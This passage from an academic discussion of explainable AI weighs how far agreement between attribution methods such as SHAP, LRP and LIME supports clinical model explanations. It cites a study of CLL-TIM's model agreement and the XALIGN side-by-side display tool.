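Agreement between methods can still be informative when they address different questions. If SHAP and LRP both place the latest heart failure code near the top, its importance does not depend on SHAP's reference patients or on LRP's rules for passing relevance through the gates. The diuretic's sign does depend on the method, which gives an evaluator reason to remove the diuretic code and rerun the model. The objection therefore applies strongly to averaged attributions but much less to intersections and partial orders, which are used to claim only that several methods support the same statement.

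Evaluators still have to measure how well agreement between attribution methods indicates a correct explanation. Agius and colleagues tested agreement among CLL-TIM's 28 models by comparing its predictions with patient outcomes. Patients in the high-risk group had events at 7.3 times the rate of those in the low-risk group when the models agreed strongly, but only 2.1 times when agreement was weaker. Explanations for real patients have no recorded outcome to compare with, but the artificial records would allow a similar test. An evaluator could check whether events selected by both SHAP and LRP are true drivers more often than events selected by only one.

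Another option is to show the explanations side by side without merging them. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) does this for random forests trained on credit and weather data. Its display shows LIME, SHAP values computed in two ways, and rules extracted from the trees, so that users can use their own knowledge to investigate contradictions. Agreement between the two SHAP columns is weak evidence because both calculate Shapley values, and agreement between either of them and LIME is more informative. Three specialists who tried the display found it useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in a prediction. The one without a background in explanation methods found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions, as many clinicians probably would.
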